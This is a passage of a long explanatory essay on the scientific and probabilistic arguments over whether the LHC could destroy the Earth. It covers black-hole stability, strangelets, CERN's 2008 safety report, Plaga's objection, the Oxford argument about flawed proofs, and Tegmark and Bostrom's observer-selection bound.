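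Cosmic rays have hit the Earth often enough for the comparison, but any black holes they made would have moved much faster than some of those the LHC might make. A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would carry at least 10<sup>17</sup> eV and travel within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light. If it interacted only weakly with matter, it would pass through the Earth in a few hundredths of a second. At the LHC, the momenta of the two protons cancel. The quarks inside them rarely carry equal shares of the momentum, so most black holes would still exceed the 11 km per second needed to escape the Earth's gravity, but a few might be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival shows that fast black holes do no harm as they pass through, but it is little evidence that a slow one would be harmless if it settled in the core. The Brookhaven committee had faced the same difficulty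 with strangelets on the Moon.

### Charged black holes would stop, neutral ones would not

Quarks have electric charge, and a black hole made from two of them would usually have some too. Physicists understand well how charged particles slow down in matter, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the particle is made of. A black hole with the charge of one electron would lose energy at the same rate as a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) moving at the same speed. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop such black holes with masses below about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop them up to well over 100 TeV, many times more than the LHC could make. If stable, charged black holes were dangerous, billions of them would by now have collected inside the Sun and the Earth.

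That leaves neutral black holes. A charged black hole could become neutral through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a very strong electric field creates particle-antiparticle pairs out of empty space. One of each pair falls in and cancels some of the charge. This process depends on much the same quantum physics as Hawking radiation. For a black hole to be both neutral and permanent, the Schwinger mechanism would have to occur without Hawking radiation, and nobody had a consistent theory in which that happens. Ellis and colleagues add that even a neutral black hole would tend to become positively charged as it crossed the Earth, because it would absorb heavy protons more readily than light electrons.

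Giddings and Mangano thought the combination very unlikely but could not strictly exclude it, so they assumed it was true. A neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity. It would collide with matter roughly once while crossing the Earth. Its typical stopping distance in matter as dense as the Earth would be about three million kilometres, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, and the Sun could not stop it either. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore not evidence of safety in this case.

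### How long would it take?

Giddings and Mangano next asked how quickly a trapped black hole would grow. At first it would be much smaller than a nucleus. It would fall back and forth through the Earth, and it could capture a nucleus only by passing close enough for its gravity to overcome the electrical forces holding the nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, matter would flow into it from all sides. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the black hole grow faster. For example, they treated the inside of the Earth as a frictionless liquid, though much of it is solid.

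The answer depends mainly on how far the abnormally strong gravity extends. With two extra dimensions (six in all, counting time), it could extend to about half a millimetre. Theories with more extra dimensions need smaller ones, so the distance shrinks to a few millionths of a millimetre with three and to less than the size of an atom with four. Beyond this distance the black hole has only ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for such a light object. The table gives the results.

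| Dimensions of space and time | Time to consume the Earth, on the fastest-growth assumptions | Time to consume a dense star, on the slowest-growth assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with space strongly curved | about 300,000 years | white dwarf: less than about 1,000 years |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | white dwarf: less than about 1,000 years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | white dwarf: up to 80 million years |
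| 8 to 11 | 100 billion years or more | neutron star: up to about 10 million years |

With seven or more dimensions, the Earth would be gone before the black hole mattered, because the Sun has about five billion years left. In the bottom row, a black hole that had been absorbing matter for 100 billion years would weigh about 100,000 tonnes and give off at most 300 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful car engine. The times in the top two rows are tens of thousands of years, which Giddings and Mangano conceded were "too short to provide comfortable constraints", so they needed other evidence to rule out these cases.

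### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. Its matter is so dense that the stopping distance for a neutral black hole drops from three million kilometres to a kilometre or two. The heaviest black holes would travel much further because they start with more momentum. Even so, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun could stop any black hole the LHC could make if there were five or six dimensions. If there were seven, stopping the heaviest ones would take a white dwarf of about 1.1 solar masses.

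Giddings and Mangano estimated that a black hole inside a white dwarf would grow about 19,000 times faster than one inside the Earth. This time they assumed the slowest growth and the fewest black holes they could justify. Even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, a suitable white dwarf should trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, and one would be enough to destroy it.

Only some white dwarfs can serve as evidence, because many have strong magnetic fields in which cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed eight with weak fields and about the mass of the Sun or more. Four were only about 100 to 150 million years old, not much longer than the 80 million years a black hole would take to destroy them in the slowest seven-dimensional case. The others were at least a billion years old, though the mass of one was in dispute.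 This small sample is enough because the stars only have to settle the cases with five and six dimensions. In those cases they should have been destroyed within a few thousand years, so even the youngest star on the list is ample evidence. With seven dimensions, a black hole would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth.

The two arguments also overlap when expressed in terms of the distance at which gravity returns to normal, regardless of the number of dimensions. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take more than three billion years to consume the Earth. Such black holes should already have destroyed white dwarfs if the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres. Both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so neither limit has to be exact.

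Neutron stars offered a further check because they are denser than white dwarfs and could stop any of these black holes, including those with eight or more dimensions that might pass through a white dwarf. But their magnetic fields are at least a hundred million gauss, strong enough to keep out most of the useful cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. A cosmic ray could make a black hole in the companion, and because the black hole was neutral, it could fly into the neutron star unaffected by the field. This argument works well if at least a tenth of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons. They also calculated what cosmic neutrinos would do, but in 2008 nobody had measured the neutrino flux they needed. They acknowledged both uncertainties and did not base their case for the Earth's safety on neutron stars.

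For the LHC to destroy the Earth with a black hole, space would need extra dimensions of the right size, the prediction of Hawking radiation would have to be wrong, some other process would have to neutralise the black hole, and the calculations about white dwarfs would have to be wrong too. These conditions are not fully independent, and how much to trust such an argument became a separate dispute. The argument is still much stronger than the 2003 one, which depended on Hawking radiation alone.

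### The 2008 report on all four fears

CERN's management had set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG) in 2007. Its report, by Ellis and colleagues, came out in June 2008 together with Giddings and Mangano's black-hole paper. The report summarised that paper and also dealt with the other three fears.

Vacuum decay was the easiest danger to rule out, because a bubble of new vacuum would expand wherever it formed, however fast the collision debris was moving. If LHC energies were enough to start one, cosmic rays would have done so billions of years ago, and large parts of the visible universe would no longer exist.

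Magnetic monopoles have to stop before they can do harm, but they stop easily. A monopole's magnetic charge is so large that matter slows it about a hundred times more strongly than it slows an ordinary charged particle. Any monopoles made by cosmic rays would therefore have collected in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. The 2003 panel had also calculated that a proton-destroying monopole would consume about a millionth of a gram of matter while passing through the planet.

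The new evidence on strangelets came from RHIC. Dar and colleagues had left the smaller safety margin for the LHC's lead collisions to further work. Ellis and colleagues instead argued that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet.

The heat of the LHC's collisions is one reason to doubt that they would produce strangelets. Strangelets, like nuclei, should fall apart at tens of billions of degrees. RHIC's collisions reached about 1.6 trillion, and the LHC's would be at least as hot. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming in such collisions to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace.

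The other reason is that a strangelet consists of quarks without matching antiquarks, and these surplus quarks are spread more thinly in higher-energy collisions. The energy of a collision creates quarks and antiquarks in equal numbers, so the surplus has to come from the protons and neutrons of the original nuclei. At higher energies it spreads over a larger volume. Experiments at RHIC had already found a thinner surplus than experiments at earlier, weaker machines, and the trend should continue at the LHC. This is quite a good argument that a more powerful machine is less likely to produce strangelets.

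The argument depends on a simple model that treats each collision as a hot oven whose temperature determines how many particles of each kind emerge. The model fitted RHIC's results closely, even for a rare particle with three strange quarks. Other proposed ways of making strangelets matched the data poorly. One, called distillation, requires a dense plasma that survives long enough to shed its strange antiquarks and keep its strange quarks. At RHIC the plasma fell apart within 10<sup>−23</sup> seconds, and experimenters saw no difference in how strange quarks and antiquarks emerged.

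RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are nearly the same size as iron nuclei, and the oven model worked for these as well as for gold. This partly answers Kent's doubt about letting iron stand in for gold, but an exotic process that happens only in the heaviest nuclei might not show up in the ordinary particles that experimenters count. Ellis and colleagues also admitted that nobody had rigorously proved that a stable strangelet must have a positive charge. They proposed to keep checking the model at the LHC, where a thousand lead collisions would be enough for a first test. This test would be among the earliest analyses of the data.

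### "No risk of any significance" and "no conceivable danger"

Ellis and colleagues took the LSAG report's case on stable black holes from Giddings and Mangano but worded their conclusion differently. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", whereas Ellis and colleagues wrote that such black holes "present no conceivable danger".

A risk of no significance may still exist. The phrase implies that someone has compared the risk with a standard and found it too small to matter, but Giddings and Mangano gave neither a probability nor a standard. The LSAG's wording leaves no risk at all. Taken literally, that can't be right, because Giddings and Mangano had just conceived of the danger in detail over ninety pages, and they needed observations of distant stars to exclude it for theories with six dimensions. Those observations could be mistaken, although much else would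 also have to be mistaken for the danger to be real.

The LSAG probably took the stronger wording from the 2003 panel, which had already denied "any conceivable threat". Its task was to review and update that panel's findings. The stronger wording was also more useful to a laboratory facing questions from the press.

### Who wrote it and who checked it

The five authors were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. Johnson describes them all as members of CERN's theory division, but the report's title page lists Tkachev at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow and the other four at CERN. CERN chose the assessors and employed at least four of them.

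The black-hole paper was not independent of this group. Mangano co-wrote it with Giddings and then helped to assess its implications, and the two thanked the other four members of the LSAG for guidance. Giddings was not on CERN's staff while he worked on the paper, but according to Johnson he already had approval for a visiting position there. CERN is one of the two affiliations listed for him on the title page. However, the paper appeared in *Physical Review D*, a leading journal of particle physics, and Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker published a separate analysis that reached the same conclusion.

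According to CERN's *Safety of the LHC* page, the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of scientists from outside CERN, reviewed and endorsed the LSAG report. This was an outside check on the physics, but a limited one. Johnson explains that the committee advises the CERN Council on the scientific merit of its programmes. Its members' job was therefore to help CERN do good physics, and they had no particular mandate to speak for the public. Complete outsiders with the right knowledge would have been hard to find, since CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research.

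None of this shows that the physicists slanted their results. They would have died with everyone else if they were wrong, which gave them a stronger incentive to be right than most safety reviewers have. The more realistic worry is that they never seriously expected to find a danger. Ellis came close to saying so in 2010, when he told *Physics World* that there was "no scientific motivation for these reviews" and called them "a foregone conclusion", though he added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its arguments were valid. Johnson treats the remark as apparent confirmation that the research was results-oriented, and notes that CERN replaced each failed argument with another while the verdict stayed the same. A kinder interpretation is that Ellis thought the cosmic-ray argument settled the matter every time, and that each new scare only required working out how it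 applied. But in 2003 that argument had a gap for neutral black holes, and closing it took a ninety-page paper.

### Rainer Plaga's objection

In August 2008, a few weeks before the first beam, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* that the gap was still open. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never radiate. Plaga accepted most of their method but proposed a black hole in between, which radiates very weakly while it is light and more strongly as it gains mass. He based this on a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002.

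In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. By then it radiates so strongly that the outward pressure holds back the matter falling in. It stops growing and turns everything it absorbs into radiation, at a rate of about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. That is 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior, or the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second. The black hole could destroy CERN and its surroundings if it were near the surface, and would eventually cause catastrophic heating and earthquakes if it were deep inside the planet.

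Inside a white dwarf, the same black hole would consume almost nothing, and its radiation would be about 10,000 times weaker than the heat the star already gives off. Astronomers would notice nothing, and the star would survive for longer than the present age of the universe. Giddings and Mangano had relied on the assumption that whatever could ruin the Earth would ruin a white dwarf sooner. In Plaga's scenario, a black hole could ruin the Earth without consuming it, so the survival of white dwarfs would not show that the Earth was safe.

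He also objected that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with masses at least three times the energy scale at which gravity becomes strong. They had left out lighter ones because no one can reliably calculate how those behave, but the LHC might make them. If these lighter black holes interacted with matter more weakly than expected, they might pass straight through white dwarfs. In the six-dimensional case, an interaction about ten times weaker could be enough.

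Plaga suggested that CERN raise the collider's energy in steps of about a factor of two and look for warning signs at each step, rather than abandon the machine. He also wanted CERN to consider safety when choosing which collisions to record, since it planned to keep data from only about one in ten million.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered Plaga within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. In the standard theory, larger black holes are cooler. Plaga's had a radius of about 10<sup>−5</sup> centimetres and should therefore emit about a tenth of a microwatt, but his figure was 10<sup>23</sup> times higher. They traced the discrepancy to his use of a formula for ordinary four-dimensional gravity, where a black hole of the masses he considered would be at least 10<sup>15</sup> times smaller and therefore far hotter. As a result, his scenario greatly strengthened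 Hawking radiation, which it was supposed to weaken. They added that their white-dwarf limits would hold even if he had not made this mistake, and that he had misquoted them and cited the literature selectively.

Plaga conceded some points in a 2009 revision of his paper. He wrote that none of Giddings and Mangano's technical conclusions were incorrect and that he differed from them only in his starting assumptions. He restored a missing "or" to the sentence he had misquoted. He also agreed to cite Unruh's 2007 talk, but quoted more of it than his critics had, including the statement that Hawking's derivation "is nonsense".

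By then Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, had used their own model to argue against catastrophic growth. Plaga accepted their result for the range they had considered, in which a critical mass in the model stays below 10,000 kilograms, but replied that experiments still allowed larger values. If the extra dimension were curved on a scale of 44 micrometres, the limit at the time, his black hole would live for about 0.3 seconds and need only 0.6 milliseconds to reach the stage of rapid growth. He never withdrew his main claim, and still saw "a definite residual risk".

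Plaga's answer about the factor of 10<sup>23</sup> was that his critics had attacked a formula he did not use. He had taken the luminosity from Casadio and Harms, and had used the four-dimensional formula only to set its overall scale. This is a weak defence, because the overall scale determines whether the black hole would emit a microwatt or release energy like a bomb. He was more convincing when he said that Casadio and Harms had set the scale in the same way, and that nobody knew how to describe a black hole in the transition between five-dimensional and four-dimensional gravity. The disaster he described looks very unlikely. His point about the lightest black holes is stronger, if only because Giddings and Mangano's reply did not address it.

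### Looking for black holes at the LHC

Physicists have since looked for black holes in years of LHC collisions. One that evaporated at once would produce a burst of many energetic particles flying off in all directions. In 2018 the CMS collaboration, which runs one of the two largest detectors, reported finding no more of these bursts in 13 TeV collisions than ordinary physics predicts. In the models it tested, it ruled out evaporating black holes with minimum masses up to about 10 TeV.

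For anyone who trusts Hawking radiation, this is good evidence that the LHC does not make black holes in that range. Someone who doubts it could reply that the search would have missed a stable, neutral black hole, which would leave the detector without a burst. Such a black hole could still be detected if it carried off momentum, because the momentum of the visible particles would then be unbalanced. CMS and its rival ATLAS have also searched for collisions of that kind, mainly to look for dark matter, and neither has found a clear excess.

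## 2005–2010: the chance that the proof of safety is itself wrong

A safety report can only give the risk of a disaster by assuming that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this point to the LHC in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). They asked how likely it was that the safety case contained an unnoticed mistake, and how much that possibility should add to the risk. They did not claim to have found a mistake in the physics.

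Let *X* be the disaster and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. A report estimates P(*X*|*A*), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The public wants to know P(*X*), the probability of the disaster whether or not the argument is sound. The two are related by a standard rule of probability:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The product on the left is roughly the risk that the report calculated. The product on the right is the risk from a flaw in the argument, calculated as the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

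Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion, but readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. The total risk then depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument were flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Calculated risk | Risk from a flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | just over 1 in a million |
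| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion |

Ord and his colleagues used one in a thousand in their example, which makes the total risk a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been wrong. With one in a million, the possible flaw would only double the report's figure.

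This correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. If the calculated risk is 10 per cent, allowing for a flaw might raise it to 10.001 per cent, and nobody would act differently. Allowing for error could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by no more than one in a billion.

"No conceivable danger" in CERN's report amounts to setting P(*X*|*A*) at zero. That eliminates the first term but doesn't change the risk from a flaw in the argument. Some risk therefore remains even when a proof of safety looks perfect, and somebody still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

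### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues looked for errors in an argument's theory, model and calculations. The theory is the general science the argument relies on, the model is a simplified picture of the particular case, and the calculations work out what the model implies.

Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because his theory left out radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside and which nobody yet knew about. He used the Earth's temperature and the way heat flows through it to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age.

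The yield prediction for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was wrong because its model was incomplete. The designers at Los Alamos understood the physics involved and predicted 4 to 8 megatons. But they had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one man. The example is uncomfortable for physicists because the same laboratory had calculated eight years earlier that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.

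NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation. Software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units, and NASA's software expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if all three parts hold, so the chance that it is sound is

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

If each of the three parts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the whole argument has about a three-in-a-thousand chance of failing. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. For example, Newton's theory of gravity is wrong in detail but accurate enough to predict an asteroid's path.

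The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument behind Dar and colleagues' limit on the risk from strangelets at RHIC. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of an error in its model or calculation, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. The limit itself was two in a billion per year. Not every error would matter, and some would make the limit too cautious, but nobody could be confident of a figure that small from this argument alone.

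### How often are papers wrong?

Ord and colleagues based a rough value of P(not *A*) on how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, published papers. A study of the MEDLINE database of biomedical research had found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. It also estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and his colleagues took this as a minimum for serious flaws, since a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing or retracting it.

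They also used records of drug doses in hospitals, where people try hard to get simple sums right because a mistake can kill. About 1 to 2 per cent of doses were wrong. They assumed that scientists would do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and estimated one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

Later figures fit the lower end of their range. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (2012) counted 73 retractions among the 76,801 items that *Science* had published since 1980, just under one in a thousand. Journals can also be slow to act. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), the average time to retraction was 33 months, and the longest was more than 25 years. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study of more than 17,000 papers that readers had reported on the website PubPeer. Only 21.5 per cent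 of them received a correction. The article also puts retractions in 2023 at over 10,000, twice the number in 2020, but that total is a poor measure of honest mistakes, because the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in a wave that began that year.

Most of this evidence comes from biology and medicine, none of it measures the error rate in collider safety reports, and some of the retractions are for fraud. CERN's case may be less likely to be wrong than an ordinary paper, because hundreds of physicists had reason to check it and hardly anyone checks an ordinary paper. But it may also be more likely to be wrong, because it tries to prove a negative in an area where the theory is incomplete, which few ordinary papers do. One in a thousand is only a reasonable guess at the chance that a single published argument is wrong.

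### The verdict on the LHC

Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from the number of deaths people might accept. Like Kent, they treated a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the expected number of deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths chosen for illustration, the risk from a flaw must satisfy

6.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*) ≤ 1,000.

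The chance that the safety case is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must therefore be no more than about 1.5 in ten million. Ord and his colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that CERN's case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious error. The chance of disaster if the case was wrong then had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. They wanted a group from several disciplines to estimate the missing numbers, although they expected the LHC to start without one.

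The LHC would pass if we set the chance of disaster after a flaw at one in a thousand, as Ord and his colleagues did in their example of the one-in-a-billion report. The expected deaths would then be 650, below the limit of 1,000. But that limit is generous. Kent had guessed that most people would accept fewer than ten deaths, and a limit of ten would require the chance of disaster after a flaw to be below 15 in a million. The formula shows which judgements people have to make, but they can make different reasonable judgements and reach opposite verdicts.

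Ord and his colleagues credited Giddings and Mangano with using three arguments, the second and third serving as backups. The argument from electric charge matters only if black holes do not evaporate, and the argument from dense stars matters only if the black holes also lose their charge. All three arguments would have to fail for the Earth to be in danger. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

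The three arguments are not independent, but this partly works in CERN's favour. Whatever prevented black holes from evaporating would probably also keep them charged, which would make the argument from charge more secure. A worse kind of dependence is that the same two physicists wrote all three arguments, so a mistaken assumption they shared could have affected more than one. Ord and his colleagues therefore recommended that other scientists repeat such work independently, and that one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it objectively.

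Accounts of the paper soon omitted these qualifications. In *Miscalculation Invalidates LHC Safety Assurances*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, KentuckyFC wrongly announced that Oxford physicists had identified a "massive miscalculation". When the *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper in 2010, the Oxford Martin School's notice, *Probing the Improbable* (2010), summarised it as concluding that the LHC's risks were larger than "the official estimates", although CERN's safety report had not estimated the probability.

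### A broken proof is not a danger

In February 2009 the security specialist Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog under the title *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*. A reader called Randall imagined publishing a proof that no pink unicorn would ever impale him. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he argued, his proof may be wrong too, but this does not give him a one-in-10,000 chance of being impaled.

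That mistake does not apply to the formula, which multiplies the chance that the argument is flawed by the chance of disaster if it is. Ord and his colleagues would not accept a low value for P(*X*|not *A*) without an argument, whereas Randall thought anyone proposing a high value had to justify it.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Scott Alexander, a blogger on reasoning, suggested a way to choose the probability to use if an argument is wrong. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, we should move back towards what we believed before seeing it, which in a race between two candidates is about 50 per cent. But in a lottery with a billion entrants, each starts with a one-in-a-billion chance. A mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour one entrant than another,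 so it gives no reason to raise any particular entrant's chance of winning.

On this view, P(*X*|not *A*) is the risk we would have assigned to the LHC without the safety argument. Alexander added that someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument can use it to reduce a risk by a factor of at most a hundred. An initial risk of one in a million would fall to about one in a hundred million, or 65 expected deaths, while an initial risk of one in a trillion would leave practically none. Alexander was criticizing online commenters who had inferred probabilities as low as one in 10<sup>25</sup> from the cosmic-ray argument. He pointed out that the simple form of that argument had a flaw, which Giddings and Mangano had needed white dwarfs to repair.

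The right starting value depends partly on the kind of flaw. In a blog post before the launch, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord had stressed that the theory itself might be false. Physicists who trusted Newton would have said there was no chance of an experiment curving space and time, and their successors already know that relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together. But the prediction of dangerous black holes also comes from a speculative theory. If physicists are wrong about extra dimensions, the LHC most likely makes no black holes, and the danger disappears along with the proof of safety. For the danger to be real, the theory would have to be right that the LHC can create black holes but wrong that they evaporate. That makes a low value for P(*X*|not *A*) easier to defend for black holes than Ord allowed, though not for dangers nobody has thought of.

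The post also repeated a claim that the LHC had about a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth with a strangelet. This looks like Dar and colleagues' figure for RHIC. If so, Ord had taken an upper limit for RHIC as an official estimate for the LHC.

Others thought that general doubts about science should not count at all. *Advancing Certainty* (2010), an essay by komponisto, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality. Yudkowsky had said that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto argued that doubt about a model needs its own evidence, like any other belief. We know why Kelvin was wrong and can avoid his mistake, so his failure is weak evidence against a calculation made today. This is a good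 reply to vague unease, but it is less effective against Ord and his colleagues' estimate of how often papers are flawed, which rested on rough evidence. They had no such evidence for the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed.

### Pencils and unknown unknowns

Ord and colleagues argued that even though no proof of safety is ever certain, their argument does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. They said that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, which means the two tiny risks cancel out.

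In a parody of a paper about hidden errors, Rob Adams, one of Schneier's readers, therefore invented a theory in which the natural state of all matter is a pencil, and a pencil that hits the ground fast enough will convert the universe. He allowed a one-in-10,000 chance that physicists' objections to such "pencilets" are wrong, and a one-in-ten chance that pencilets exist if they are wrong. That gives a risk of one in 100,000. Adams declared that the expected deaths were in the millions, but he miscalculated, and the correct figure is about 60,000.

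The pencil parody is a good objection to anyone who gives every imaginable disaster a non-negligible probability. It is a weaker objection to the LHC paper, because physicists with no wish to stop the collider had predicted that it might make black holes. But someone has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to count, and that is usually the experts whose judgement is in question. Delay could also do harm, since, as Randall pointed out, the LHC might lead to technology that human survival one day depends on. That seems a weak reason to hurry, because the same discoveries could come a few years later, but it shows that not acting can carry risks outside the parody too.

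The philosopher Robert Crease rejected this style of reasoning in *Unknown unknowns* (2016), though he was answering a poet's article in the *Huffington Post*, not the Oxford paper. He distinguished established probabilities, which come from sound principles and records of actual events, from fictive ones, which come from untested assumptions, and he thought it foolish to act on the fictive kind. This is a reasonable objection to inventing a value for P(*X*|not *A*). But the low numbers in the safety debate also came from untested assumptions, so if fictive probabilities cannot justify closing a collider, those numbers cannot justify running one.

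Ord and his colleagues also applied their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that people should take reports at face value. A calculated risk of one in a billion, which their method raises to one in a million, would still rise to about

0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>,

a hundred times the report's figure. The result still depends on the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster that they assumed at the start.

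### Survivors make poor witnesses

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, so history may not offer a better starting value. The Earth has lasted four and a half billion years under constant cosmic rays, and no experiment has ever destroyed it, but people can only look back on a history that they survived. This is called an observer selection effect.

Observers who judge catastrophic risk from their own planet's past tend to underestimate it. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of a thousand inhabited planets and leaves survivors on only one in ten of those it strikes. Observers then remain on the 500 planets that escaped and on 50 of the others. If they all study their own past, only 50 of the 550, about 9 per cent, will find a catastrophe there, although the true rate was 50 per cent. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no surviving planet would find one,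 however common it was. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this tendency with a toy model and defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" for it.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that many earlier limits on such disasters gave a false sense of security for this reason. The Earth's survival seemed compatible even with vacuum decay sterilising a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because we could have been extremely lucky. Ord and his colleagues later cited this as a real case of a hidden flaw, and said that RHIC had run for five years before anyone noticed that its safety report was flawed.

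That criticism is a little harsh on the Brookhaven report, because much of the evidence about strangelets came from objects other than the Earth. If a strangelet had consumed a distant star, we could still be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom used the same kind of evidence: no planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This evidence has a gap only if the destruction of one object would also have destroyed the Earth, for instance by sending out more strangelets.

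Vacuum decay is the disaster whose risk we cannot judge by looking elsewhere in the universe. The bubble it creates expands at the speed of light, so nobody can see it coming, and every observer sees a universe that looks intact.

### The Earth's date of birth

Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, got round this by asking when observers should expect their planet to have formed. If disasters were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce a late planet, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

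Let τ be the average time between disasters in any one region. The chance that the region survives for a time *t* is *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. Suppose one planet formed five billion years after the Big Bang and another formed at nine billion. If τ is one billion years, the later planet's region is only *e*<sup>−4</sup>, or about 2 per cent, as likely as the earlier one's to survive until its planet forms. If τ is ten billion years, it is 67 per cent as likely. Nobody knows how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve after that, but if it takes equally long on early and late planets, the extra wait reduces both chances in the same proportion and leaves these percentages unchanged.

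Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. For each value of τ, they calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as the Earth or later. That chance is below 5 per cent if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1 per cent if it is less than 1.1 billion. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural disasters sterilise a habitable planet no more than about once in a billion years.

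To apply their limit on natural disasters to colliders, they used the Brookhaven report's suggestion that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least a thousand times more often than an accelerator would. Dividing one in a billion by a thousand limits the yearly risk to 10<sup>−12</sup>, or one in a trillion. Tegmark told Discover, in *Doomsday Odds Calculated*, that "the fabric of space and time is quite robust".

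For vacuum decay, a factor of a thousand is extremely cautious, since the Brookhaven committee had counted more than 10<sup>35</sup> comparable natural collisions for each one at RHIC. The factor is less secure for strangelets, because it holds only if equivalent collisions occur in nature, and Kent had questioned whether iron nuclei could stand in for gold. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves pointed out that the limit does not cover dangers with no natural counterpart, such as engineered microbes.

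Tegmark and Bostrom called the result "reassuringly small". With 6.5 billion people alive, it meant at most 0.0065 expected deaths a year, far below any figure Kent had objected to at RHIC. This bound on the annual risk was still a thousand times higher than the 10<sup>−15</sup> that Kent had derived from Britain's radiation rules. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes in their first version. He posted a response, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), the day after the date on their revised paper, but withdrew it and promised a new version.

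The limit of 10<sup>−12</sup> depends on a model of how planets form, on the Brookhaven analysis, and on a way of reasoning about observers that philosophers still dispute. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that any of these is badly wrong, and the yearly chance of disaster in that case is more than one in a billion, then the risk from a flaw is larger than 10<sup>−12</sup>.

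## 2008–2010: the American lawsuits

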